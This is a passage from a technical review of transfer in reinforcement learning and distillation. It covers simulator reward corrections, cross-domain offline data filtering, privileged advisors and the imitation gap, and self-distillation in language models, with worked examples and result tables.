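Engineers who have some experience from the target can use it to change the simulator's rewards. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) penalise transitions that are common in the simulator but rare in the target. For example, if the real world has a wall that the simulator lacks, the learner loses reward whenever it walks through where the wall would be.

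The size of the correction follows from comparing two distributions over trajectories, where a trajectory $\tau$ is a whole sequence of states and actions. In the source, policy $\pi$ produces $\tau$ with a probability $q(\tau)$ whose logarithm is

$$\log q(\tau) = \log p_1(s_1) + \sum_t \Big[\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) + \log p_{\text{source}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $p_1$ is the distribution of starting states. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the desired behaviour in the target by a distribution $p$ that favours trajectories with high reward that the target's dynamics also make likely. Up to a constant,

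$$\log p(\tau) = \log p_1(s_1) + \sum_t \Big[r_t + \log p_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Training should bring $q$ as close as possible to $p$. The usual measure of the difference is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over trajectories from $q$. The starting distribution cancels, and minimising what remains is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_t r_t + \log\frac{p_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_{\text{source}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)} - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

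The middle term is the reward correction, $\Delta r$, which is zero wherever the simulator matches the real world. The final term is a standard bonus for varied behaviour.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the method, called DARC, trains two classifiers to guess which world a record came from. One sees the state, action and next state, while the other sees only the state and action. By Bayes' rule,

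$$\Delta r = \log\frac{c(\text{target}\mid s,a,s')}{c(\text{source}\mid s,a,s')} - \log\frac{c(\text{target}\mid s,a)}{c(\text{source}\mid s,a)}$$

where $c$ is a classifier's estimated probability. The subtraction matters because one world may simply supply more records of a particular action.

Suppose a joint works in the simulator but is broken on the robot. A command produces a certain movement with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.01 in the target, so the correction should be $\log(0.01/0.9) = -4.5$. Suppose the source also supplied ten times as many records of this command as the target. A perfect classifier that sees the movement gives odds of 1 to 900 that the record came from the target, and the logarithm of these odds is −6.8. Without seeing the movement, it gives odds of 1 to 10, whose logarithm is −2.3. Subtracting the second logarithm from the first gives the correction, −4.5.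 If the movement originally earned a reward of 1, adding the correction lowers it to −3.5, which encourages the learner to find a solution that doesn't use the joint.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four simulated robots. Three had a joint disabled only in the target, and the fourth faced an obstacle only in the target. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat learning directly in the target with five to ten times less experience there. In another experiment, a humanoid received no task reward. Episodes ended after a fall in the target but not in the source, so the correction penalised continuing after a fall, and the humanoid learned to stay standing for nearly the whole episode.

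The ratio causes problems when either probability is zero. If a transition is impossible in the target, the exact correction is minus infinity, but a trained classifier will give a large finite penalty that has the desired effect. The problem is more serious if the source can never produce a transition that occurs in the target, because the learner never practises it and no change of reward can help. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore assume that everything possible in the target is also possible in the source, and suggest adding noise to simulators that are too predictable.

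Rare accidents cause a different problem, because the correction can be too small to change the learner's choice of route. If the chance of slipping on the ledge is 0.1% in the source and 3% in the target, the correction for a safe step is $\log(0.97/0.999) = -0.03$. The correction for a fall is $\log(0.03/0.001) = +3.4$, a small bonus, because falls are more typical of the target. Since falls are rare in the source, the correction there averages only −0.026 per step, or about −0.13 per crossing. This raises the ledge's apparent penalty from 5.5 to about 5.6, and the learner still prefers it to the detour, although its true penalty in the target is 18.8. If the engineer divided all rewards by 100, the same correction would be large enough to make the learner take the detour, apart from any effect of the bonus for varied behaviour, even though rescaling the rewards doesn't change which route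 is best.

DARC is therefore better at removing strategies that are almost impossible in the target than at accounting for accidents that are rarer in the source than in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that its policy is nearly optimal if the best target policy earns about the same return in both worlds. But the shortfall they allow is proportional to the largest possible return, so the guarantee gives little protection against rare accidents that greatly reduce the return. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, a 2024 follow-up, objects that the corrected reward makes the policy's behaviour *in the source* resemble good target behaviour, which doesn't guarantee good performance in the target. The follow-up adds a stage of imitation learning to deal with this.

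### Why similar dynamics is a poor filter

DARC can practise in the simulator and collect new experience in the target. Much recent work assumes that the learner can do neither and must learn from a large set of source recordings, often about a million transitions, and a small set from the target, sometimes only 5,000. The usual tests involve simulated robots such as the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Researchers create the target by changing the robot's limbs or joint limits, or the friction or gravity, so the target is another simulator, not a real robot. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

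Merging source and target data can teach the learner things that are false in the target, so several methods keep only the source transitions that look most like target ones. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, show that this can work poorly. Half of their source recordings came from a Hopper with the target's body that moved at random, and the other half from an expert Hopper with a larger head. IGDF, a filter based only on dynamics, selected only the random recordings because their dynamics matched the target's exactly. The resulting policy scored 39. Their own method, DVDF, also selected some of the expert recordings and scored 67.

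DVDF gives each source transition the score

$$g = \lambda h + (1-\lambda)A$$

Here $h$ measures how well the transition fits the target's dynamics. $A$ is the action's *advantage*, how much better it is than the state's usual value, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.7 and kept the highest-scoring half of each batch. For example, a random movement with $h=0.9$ and $A=0.1$ would score 0.66. An expert movement with $h=0.7$ and $A=0.9$ would rank higher, at 0.76, despite its less accurate dynamics.

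This score can be wrong because DVDF learns the advantage entirely from source recordings. If the source walker is sure-footed, the ledge gets a high advantage, and most of the walker's steps there look just like a clumsy walker's safe steps. The ledge would pass both parts of the test even though it is the wrong route for the clumsy walker.

The advantage becomes even less reliable when the recordings come from several sources. If a value estimate mixes equal numbers of sure-footed and clumsy walkers without distinguishing them, it gives the ledge a penalty of about 12.2, so the ledge looks better than the detour for every walker. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls this error *value misassignment*.

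Their method, V2A, first trains a network to summarise the dynamics of each source trajectory in a short list of numbers, $z$. All the steps in a trajectory share the same $z$, since a robot's body doesn't change during a run. V2A then learns a separate advantage $A(s,a,z)$ for each kind of dynamics and uses it in a score like DVDF's. In a demonstration on the two-legged HalfCheetah, the source set combined expert recordings from the target with mediocre recordings from an altered robot. DVDF kept many of the mediocre recordings and scored 46, while V2A kept mostly expert ones and scored 63.

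### Editing a recording instead of discarding it

A filter throws away transitions that might be useful after a small change. Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, keep the recorded states and replace the action with one that should produce the same movement in the target. Their method, STC, works as follows:

1. An inverse dynamics model, like the one Cao and Sadigh used, learns from the target recordings.
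2. For each source transition, this model proposes a new action. A reward model adjusts the reward to match.
3. A forward model, which also learns from the target recordings, predicts the movement that each action would cause. STC accepts the new action if its squared prediction error is less than $\lambda$ times that of the original action. Otherwise it keeps the original transition.

Suppose a command of 10 units moves a joint 5 cm in the source, but the target's weaker motor moves it only 0.4 cm per unit. The inverse model should replace 10 with 12.5. The forward model predicts 4 cm for the old command and 5 cm for the new one, so STC accepts the change.

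Now suppose the motor can't go above 11 units. The closest possible command moves the joint 4.4 cm, so the squared error falls from 1 to 0.36, and with $\lambda = 1$ STC accepts this change too. The corrected record still shows a movement of 5 cm, which the target robot can't make. The feasibility scores described earlier would reduce the influence of such a record, but STC checks only whether the new action fits better than the old one.

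Yan and colleagues set $\lambda = 5$ on some tasks, so the check accepts corrections with up to five times the original error, although they describe it as requiring a substantially smaller error. The two models also learn from the same 5,000 transitions, so they may be wrong in the same places. In a test with expert target recordings on a walking robot with altered limbs, STC scored 32.9, while simply merging the data scored 37.0 and OTDF, a filter based on similarity, scored 49.9. STC did better than both on most other tasks.

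### Comparing what a transition is worth

Transitions that look almost identical can have very different consequences. In *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Long (2026) describe a robot that lifts its leg to the same height and angle in two environments. The robot jumps far and lands stably when its upper body is light, but topples forward when it is heavy.

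Their method, TABB, therefore looks at how each source transition would change the learner's value estimates. When a learner updates the value of an action, it moves its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. TABB calculates this quantity once with the recorded reward and next state, and once with the reward $\hat r$ and next state $\hat s'$ that a model predicts for the target:

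$$m = \left|\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big) - \big(\hat r + \gamma V(\hat s')\big)\right|$$

The value function $V$ learns only from target recordings. Each source transition has a weight proportional to $e^{-m}$. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and the rewards agree. If the recorded next state is worth 10 and the predicted one is worth 9.9, the transition's relative weight is about 0.91, even if the two states look very different. If the predicted state is worth only 8, the weight falls to 0.14.

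TABB uses source recordings to estimate values but does not train the policy to imitate them. When Liu and Long also trained the policy to imitate the recordings, the score on a Hopper task fell from 64.6 to 23.4.

They also replayed 10,000 source actions in the target to measure the true errors in these value updates. The errors rose with $m$ on both robots they tested, but a standard similarity measure ranked the transitions badly. On the two-legged Walker2d, the transitions it rated least similar to target ones had smaller errors. This is good evidence against filtering by similarity, but weaker evidence for TABB, because $m$ estimates the same error that the test measured.

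The next table gives each method's main result as an average score per task, calculated from the published totals.

| Method | Tasks | Compared with | Average score of the other method | Average score of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVDF | 20 | IGDF, a similarity filter | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| V2A | 24 | DVDF | 57.3 | 65.1 |
| STC | 24 | OTDF, a similarity filter | 34.1 | 43.6 |
| TABB | 12 | MOBODY, which generates target-like data | 37.6 | 48.7 |

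The tasks and the amounts of target data differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Each method gained about 8 to 11 points per task over the comparison method in its row, but every method's average score remained far below expert level. The gains also depend on the test. On V2A's mixed sources, DVDF improved on IGDF by less than 4 points, about half its original gain.

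All four methods depend on what the small target set contains. If it includes no falls, it gives TABB's value function no data on how bad a fall is, and it gives the model that predicts the next state no data on when one happens. Disagreement among several models or simulators may reveal such gaps, but none of the four methods uses it that way.

### Correcting the simulator itself

With measurements from a real robot, engineers can also correct the simulator before the policy trains in it. One way is to adjust each command before it reaches the simulated motors:

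$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \delta_t\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the original simulator and $\delta_t$ is the output of a small network. To train the network, engineers start the simulator in a recorded state, give it the recorded commands and reward the network when the simulated motion matches the real one. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that can jump only because its motors are too strong. The network learns to weaken the leg commands, and the policy then trains with the weaker legs. Engineers remove the network when the policy moves to the real robot, whose motors are already weak.

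Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, applied this idea to the Unitree G1 humanoid, using only 6.5 minutes of recorded walking. Starting each replay correctly was difficult because the simulated feet sink slightly into the ground, and the depth determines the force. Raising the robot by 2 mm cuts the supporting force by about half. If the replay started at the wrong depth, the network would learn to compensate for the bad start instead of correcting the motors. The researchers therefore trained other networks to infer the right foot height and angle from the robot's joint and motion sensors.

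The correction reduced the error in total torque by 69.2% on recordings of running, which it had not learned from. The uncorrected and corrected simulators received the same commands from the same starting states. Total torque is summed over all joints, so errors in different joints can partly cancel out. In a separate test, a second simulator with different motor settings took the place of the real robot. The correction reduced the error in joint position from 0.0720 to 0.0184 radians, or from about 4.1 to 1.1 degrees. The replays in this test began from exactly known states, so the improvement can't have come from compensating for errors in the starting states.

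Policies trained in the corrected simulator also performed better on the real robot. The running policy used 20% less torque at similar speeds. At a commanded speed of 3 metres per second, it kept up, while the policy from the uncorrected simulator overheated the motors within seconds. Error in controlling the robot's pulling force fell by 42.8%. After further training for higher jumps, the robot landed safely with the policy from the corrected simulator but failed on landing with the other.

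The policies from the uncorrected simulator had trained with extra randomisation of the robot's own settings, and those from the corrected simulator had not. The experiments therefore compare a learned correction with randomisation and don't isolate the effect of the correction. They are still good evidence that a few minutes of measurement can be more useful than guessing a range for each setting.

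*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a more flexible version that corrects the simulated motors at every step of the physics calculation, instead of once per policy decision. It can represent effects, such as complicated friction, that changing the command can't reproduce. Neither kind of motor correction can add a missing wall to the simulator. Fey and colleagues also assume flat ground when they infer the position of the feet. A robot that has to walk on ice would need recordings and tests on ice before anyone relied on it.

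## What if the advisor sees more, or has different abilities?

Besides experience, a simulator can supply the exact position of every object, which a real robot has to estimate from camera images. Engineers can therefore train a *privileged advisor*, an advisor that learns from information the learner will never have.

Learning by trial and error is slow from camera images, especially when rewards are rare, and much faster from a short list of exact numbers. Engineers therefore train the advisor on the numbers, then train the learner to copy it from images alone. Sometimes the advisor needs no training. In navigation tasks, for example, a shortest-path program that reads the full map can give the right move at every step. The learner then gets an instruction for each step instead of an occasional reward.

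The plan works if the learner can see everything the advisor's choices depend on. Otherwise the learner is like the pupil copying a card player who can see every hand. The performance lost this way is called the *imitation gap*.

### Poisoned doors

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows how large the gap can be with a game called poisoned doors. In the four-door version, the first door has a lock with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1 for entering the code correctly. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each episode, hides a reward of 2, and the other two each hide a penalty of 2. The advisor knows which door hides the reward of 2 and always opens it. The learner doesn't know, so its best plan is to learn the code and open the first door.

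A learner that imitates the advisor never tries the code, because the advisor never does. It sees the advisor open doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often, for no visible reason. If the learner opens them with probabilities $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$, imitation training minimises

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\log p_2 + \log p_3 + \log p_4\right)$$

which is smallest when all three probabilities are 1/3. The perfectly trained imitator therefore guesses, and its expected reward is $(2-2-2)/3$, or about −0.67. With $N$ doors it is

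$$-\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}$$

which approaches −2 as the number of doors grows. The learner would do better by entering a wrong code, which earns 0.

More demonstrations don't help, since they only confirm that the three doors are equally likely. Weihs and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. If the learner sees only $o$ when the true state is $s$, the best imitator follows

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{advisor}}(a \mid s) \mid o\right]$$

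This is the average of what the advisor would do in all the states that look like $o$, with common states counting for more.

Such an average can be bad even when no door is poisoned. In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, has its goal at one end, and sees only the neighbouring cells. The advisor can see the goal and walks straight to it, left half the time and right half the time. The imitator therefore wanders at random until it is next to an end. If each end is ten cells away, it needs about 91 steps on average, compared with 19 if it picked a direction and turned back when the goal wasn't there. In experiments with a two-dimensional version, learners did better when they imitated advisors whose range of vision was closer to their own.

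Following imitation with trial and error doesn't necessarily fix the problem. The imitator of the poisoned-doors advisor has learned to ignore the locked door, so it has to unlearn that habit and then find the code by chance. Weihs and colleagues point out that it would do better to skip imitation and learn by trial and error from the start.

Imitation also loses information about how much each outcome is worth. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes a game in which a prize is equally likely to be behind the left door, where it is worth 2, or the right door, where it is worth 1. The advisor knows where the prize is, so it opens each door half of the time. An imitator that doesn't know, but opens each door equally often, averages 0.75. Always opening the left door would average 1, but the advisor's actions don't show that the left-hand prize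 is larger.

### Imitating only what the learner can predict

The remedy of Weihs and colleagues, called ADVISOR, combines imitation with trial and error and decides in each state which should count for more. The learner's network has an extra output that learns only to imitate the advisor, using what the learner can see. If this output can't predict the advisor's action, the learner probably lacks some information that the advisor used. The method measures the difference $d(s)$ between the advisor's action probabilities and the predicted ones, and gives imitation the weight

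$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

Learning from reward gets the remaining weight, $1 - w(s)$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly trust falls as predictions get worse.

At the start of the poisoned-doors game, the extra output gives the advisor's choice a probability of 1/3, so the difference is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. With $\alpha = 4$, imitation has a weight of 1/81, and the learner relies almost entirely on reward. In a state where the output gives the advisor's action a probability of 99%, imitation has a weight of 0.96.

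Each method's score is the best result expected from ten random choices of settings. On poisoned doors, pure imitation scored −0.59, close to the −0.67 that the theory predicts, and existing mixtures of imitation and trial and error also scored below zero. ADVISOR scored 1, the most a learner can earn without the hidden information. Plain trial and error scored 0, so the reward alone can't explain ADVISOR's success. The advisor probably helped with the code, because once the learner has begun to enter it, the next symbol is the same in every episode and therefore easy to copy.

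Agents trained with ADVISOR reached given coordinates in simulated homes 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for agents trained by trial and error and 76.7% for those trained by imitation. When the task was to find a named kind of object, ADVISOR agents succeeded about twice as often as trial-and-error agents after a tenth of the training, but slightly less often by the end (29.9% against 31.6%).

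The weight ADVISOR gives to advice depends on whether the learner can predict it, not on whether it is good. A sure-footed advisor that always takes the ledge is perfectly predictable, so a clumsy learner would give its advice nearly full weight, even though the learner might fall. ADVISOR therefore handles differences in information but not differences in body or goal.

ADVISOR can keep a learner from following bad advice, but it can also prevent the learner from benefiting from a good advisor. Li, Xie and Lu tested it on simulated robots whose learners had no velocity readings and received noisy versions of the other readings. On the four-legged Ant, ADVISOR treated the fully informed advisor as impossible to imitate and did no better than plain trial and error.

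### Keeping the advisor within the learner's reach

Engineers who train their own advisor can keep it from becoming impossible to imitate. Li, Xie and Lu propose guided policy optimization, in which the advisor and learner train together. In each round, the advisor improves by trial and error with full information, the learner copies the improved version, and the advisor then moves back towards what the learner managed to copy.

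The example of two doors with unequal prizes shows why this helps. Both agents might begin by opening each door half of the time. One round of improvement could raise the advisor's chance of opening the correct door to 60% when the prize is on the left, but only to 55% when it is on the right, because the left-hand prize is worth more. The advisor then opens the left door 60% of the time when the prize is on the left and 45% of the time when it is on the right, so the learner copies the average and opens it 52.5% of the time. Both agents start the next round from there, and the learner gradually moves towards always opening the left door. In the experiment, the learner found this policy by imitation alone.

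The method also generally beat the alternatives on the noisy robot tasks and on 15 tests of memory. But on harder memory tests, it did worse when the researchers let the advisor get further ahead, because the learner forgot details that the advisor was using and could no longer catch up.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, keep the private information out of the advisor's decisions altogether. Their method repeats the first three of these steps until training ends:

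1. The advisor acts, and the system records what the advisor and the learner would each see at every moment.
2. Two encoders, one for each view, learn to turn views of the same moment into nearly identical lists of numbers, and views of different moments into different lists. Information that appears in only one view doesn't help to match the pairs, so the encoders tend to drop it.
3. The advisor improves by trial and error, using only its list of numbers to choose actions.
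4. After training, the learner takes over the advisor's policy and feeds it the list from its own view.

In step 3, the rewards may change the policy but not the encoders. Without this rule, the advisor's encoder learns to pass on private information because doing so raises the reward.

In Corners, one of the four test tasks, an agent starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid, and only the advisor knows which corner is the target. An ordinary advisor gets there in four moves, but the learner has to visit the corners in turn, which takes at least 16 moves on average. In TunnelVision, the advisor sees all the neighbouring cells, while the learner sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to look for obstacles. In CollectHealth, the learner uses a camera to find five boxes in a room, while the advisor knows the boxes' exact positions. In QuarterCheetah, the learner sees a simulated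 running robot in partly masked images.

The table shows the learner's success rate, or its return for QuarterCheetah, averaged over five runs. In DAgger, a form of cloning, the learner acts and the advisor labels each state the learner reaches with the action the advisor would have taken there.

| Task | Cloning | DAgger | Trial and error, no advisor | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 24% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
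| TunnelVision | 12% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 28% | 84% | 78% | 98% |
| QuarterCheetah | −268 | −484 | 1,824 | 2,510 |

On the two grid tasks, the learner didn't need an advisor, and imitating an ordinary one greatly hurt its performance. RAIL beats trial and error only on the two tasks with images, where engineers would also most want an advisor.

Two checks support this explanation. When the researchers gave the learners the advisor's information, ordinary imitation methods matched or approached the advisor's performance. The researchers also trained a separate network to guess the target corner from the RAIL advisor's list of numbers. The network was right 25.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, although it could determine the agent's position perfectly from the same list. Separately, when the researchers let rewards change the encoders, the learner's success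 on Corners fell from 100% to 28%.

The same three researchers tried an earlier version of the idea in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026). Learners succeeded 100% of the time on TunnelVision and 98% on CollectHealth, compared with 19% and 47% for cloning.

RAIL needs both views of the same moments, which a simulator can easily provide but separate recordings can't. It also comes with no guarantee that the encoders remove everything private.

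### A language model that has seen the answer

In *on-policy self-distillation*, a language model acts as its own privileged advisor. As the learner, it sees a problem and writes an attempt. As the advisor, it also sees a worked solution, and at each point in the attempt it gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the advisor's.

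Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured how much seeing the solution helps a model. They cut attempts at mathematics problems short at various points and let the model continue with or without the solution. When a model with 1.7 billion parameters continued attempts that had originally failed, it reached the correct answer in 77% of cases with the solution and 37% without it. Seeing only the final answer raised the rate from 37% to 61%, while seeing an unrelated solution lowered it to 32%. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the solution made little difference: the model was correct in 99% of cases with it and 95% without it.

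The advisor therefore knows most in the cases where the learner is least able to imitate it. Hossain and colleagues prove the counterpart of the averaging result for poisoned doors. A learner that can't see the solution can at best match the advisor's average over all the solutions that fit what it does see. If the advisor would write "12" in half of these cases and "15" in the other half, the learner does best by giving each a probability of 50%. Further training can't remove the remaining loss of $\log 2$, because the learner still can't see the solution.

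Unlike the random position of the reward in the doors example, the solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so a better model may be able to work it out. The advisor's advantage on failed attempts did shrink, from 40 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 17 at 4 billion. Self-distillation also helped larger models less, raising average scores on three sets of competition problems by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion.

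About 70% of the attempts used for training never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit first. To address this, Hossain and colleagues introduced OASIS, which samples eight attempts at each problem and trains only on the shortest correct one. The advisor now sees another of the model's own attempts, usually one without a verified answer, instead of a worked solution. This raised scores by 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points at the three sizes.

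On successful attempts, the advisor's probabilities hardly depended on what it had been shown, which helps explain why a failed attempt can replace the solution. At 1.7 billion parameters, the solution's content accounted for only about 30% of the overall difference between advisor and learner. Most of the rest came from the format of the advisor's prompt.

The evidence that ordinary self-distillation fails in larger models is weaker than it looks from these figures. In a second comparison, where it trained on more problems, ordinary self-distillation gained about 2.2 points at 8 billion parameters, only one point less than OASIS. At 4 billion, the two methods were level. OASIS also has to generate far more text. In one 100-step run, it generated 43.5 million tokens, compared with 2.76 million for ordinary self-distillation.

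### Targets the learner can't reach

*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) uses different measurements to show how the informed advisor's hindsight causes trouble. Because the advisor has information about how the solution ends, it gives high probability to words that the learner would be very unlikely to produce at that point. This happened most near the end of an attempt, and more often when the solution was long. A learner that copies such words may jump to the answer without the steps that justify it. In one example, a model trained this way cited a "reference solution" that it had never been given.

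Seeing the solution didn't always make the advisor reliable either. Zhang gave it four tries at each problem. At least one try was correct for 90.2% of problems with solutions shorter than 128 tokens, but for only 9.1% of those with solutions of 768 to 1,024 tokens. Problems with long solutions are usually harder, so length may not be the cause. For some of the longest solutions, the advisor did up to 9.1 points worse with the whole solution than with part of it. Both 9.1 figures are about one-eleventh, which suggests that the group with the longest solutions had very few problems.

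Zhang's remedy uses two versions of the advisor. One sees only the first half of the solution, without the answer, and gives probabilities $q_{\text{half}}$. The other sees everything and gives $q_{\text{full}}$. The learner's target is

$$\log q = \log q_{\text{half}} + \lambda\left(\log q_{\text{full}} - \log q_{\text{half}}\right) - C$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda = 0$ the learner copies the half-informed advisor, and with $\lambda = 1$ it copies the fully informed one. If the only options are to state the answer now or continue the reasoning, and the two advisors give the first option 20% and 80%, then $\lambda = 0.6$ produces a target of 57%.

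Across seven tests in mathematics, programming, science and medicine, this method averaged 70.3, compared with 67.9 for copying the fully informed advisor and 65.2 for copying the half-informed one. The scores on the two mathematics tests match those from the best value of $\lambda$ for each test, 0.8 on the first and 0.6 on the second. Using 0.8 for both would have left the method tied with full imitation on the second test, and using 0.6 for both would have reduced its lead on the first to 0.6 points. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from choosing $\lambda$ after seeing the results.

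Zhang also counted how often a model took an unsupported shortcut. At the end of training there were 18 cases, compared with 23 under full imitation, a difference that could easily be chance. The averages over 21 checkpoints were 7.5 and 13.0, which is somewhat better evidence, although successive checkpoints of one run aren't independent.

### Can an advisor be too able?

Even an advisor with no hidden information may reason in a way the learner can't follow. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten language models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each learned from worked solutions to problems in MATH, a collection of 7,500 training problems, and then took five mathematics tests.

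The researchers made two comparisons. In the first, one advisor wrote long solutions in which it reconsidered its steps and tried alternatives, while another of similar size wrote short ones. In the second, one advisor had 72 billion parameters and the other had 3 billion. To keep the comparisons fair, the researchers used only problems that both advisors in a pair had solved. The table shows how many points the learner gained or lost in average score when it learned from the more demanding advisor.

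| Learner | Long instead of short solutions | Large instead of small advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.6 | +1.6 |
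| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | +3.8 | +4.3 |

All five learners with 3 billion parameters or fewer did worse with long solutions, and all five larger ones did better. The effect of the advisor's size was less clear. Only the three smallest learners did better with the small advisor, and for one of them the difference was under a point.

Small learners seem to have picked up the style of long reasoning without the ability to use it. In one case, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on long solutions kept repeating itself and never stopped. This model averaged 45.9 when trained on a mixture of one long solution to four short ones, compared with 43.4 on short solutions alone and 40.3 on long ones alone. Small models that already specialised in mathematics had less trouble with demanding advisors, so Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that a lack of subject knowledge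 is part of the problem.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) re-examined these experiments and added each Qwen learner's score from before it had an advisor. In most cases, learning from either advisor made the learner worse, which is negative transfer as defined in the first section. The original comparison therefore mostly showed which advisor did less harm.

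They also object to keeping only the problems that both advisors solved. That filter is sensible for comparing styles of reasoning, but it removes the main practical benefit of a stronger advisor, which is solving more problems and harder ones. They left out learners larger than their advisors because people usually distil a large model to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run.

Their own experiments used 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles. They chose tasks on which the advisors' average score was at least 30 points above the learners', so that there was something to learn. Each learner trained on all of its advisor's correct solutions. The researchers then looked for a capacity gap, a pattern in which the weaker advisor is better for the smallest learners but loses that advantage as learners get larger.

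Learning helped on 11 tasks when the advisors differed in size (14 billion parameters against 72 billion), and 8 of these showed the pattern. When the advisors differed in the length of their reasoning, learning helped on 10 tasks, and only 2 showed it. This nearly reverses the earlier result, in which length had the clearer effect. But most results came from single runs, with only about 100 test questions per task. When the researchers repeated four tasks three times each, no capacity gap was consistent across runs.

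On two tasks where one advisor was much better than the other, the stronger advisor's learners did as well as or better than the weaker advisor's at every size. The stronger advisor had supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions on these tasks, and most of its advantage disappeared when the researchers used equal numbers from each advisor. So a stronger advisor seems to help mainly by supplying more correct examples, with little sign that learners gain more from each one.

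The two studies are compatible. An advisor's reasoning can be too elaborate for a small learner, but the extra correct solutions it provides can often help more than the elaborate reasoning hurts. Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend first checking that distillation improves the learner at all, then preferring the stronger advisor if the candidates differ substantially. Both studies used models from 2024, so the effects may appear at different sizes in newer models.

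### Advice in words

The imitation gap arises because the advisor is absent when the learner acts. An advisor that stays can tell the learner what it knows. One language model can advise another this way, whatever their sizes, because both work with text. In the poisoned-doors game, an advisor that names the right door raises the learner's reward from 1 to 2.

But the learner then depends on the advisor's accuracy and goals. If the named door is right with probability $q$, following the advice earns an average of

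$$2q - 2(1-q) = 4q - 2$$

This is better than the locked door only if $q$ is above 0.75. An advisor with a different objective, such as getting door 2 opened as often as possible, might name that door every time. It would be right in a third of episodes, and a learner that trusted it would average −0.67, the same as guessing.

A subtler advisor could name the right door in 60% of episodes and door 2 in the rest. Since door 2 is sometimes right anyway, its advice would be correct about 73% of the time, and following it would earn 0.93 per episode. The learner would need about 2,800 episodes to tell from its rewards that the locked door is better. But it could usually detect the advisor's preference for door 2 within about 15 episodes, because the advisor would recommend that door 60% of the time instead of a third. This check works only if the learner knows how often each door should be right.

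## How can a learner find the situations where borrowed behaviour is dangerous?

Some advice is often wrong but does little harm, while other advice is rarely wrong but can wreck a robot. To find the dangerous situations, a learner has to estimate both the chance that the advice is wrong and the extra cost if it is:

$$\text{danger}(s) = P(\text{error in } s) \times \text{extra cost of an error in } s$$

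The table applies this to a walker following borrowed advice, with invented figures and costs counted in steps.

| Situation | Chance of an error | Extra cost of an error | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle on flat ground | 40% | 2 | 0.8 |
| Narrow ledge | 3% | 100 | 3 |
| Bridge with a railing | 0.01% | 100 | 0.01 |

The chance of an error is highest at the puddle, and the penalty for an error is the same at the bridge and the ledge, so neither measure alone singles out the ledge as the most dangerous place. If stopping to ask for help carries a penalty of 1, the walker should ask only at the ledge.

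Most of the measures in earlier sections cover only one of the two factors, the stakes or the chance that the advice is wrong. Torrey and Taylor's importance score estimates the stakes, though it relies on the advisor's own values. Unfamiliar states, large feasibility distances and differences in value between tasks are signs that advice may be wrong, but they could be the same at the puddle and on the ledge, where the stakes differ.

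A learner can cross safely several times in a row even when the chance of slipping is high. On the ledge, it should therefore assume the highest chance of slipping that is consistent with its experience, but at the puddle a rough guess is enough.

### Disagreement among simulators

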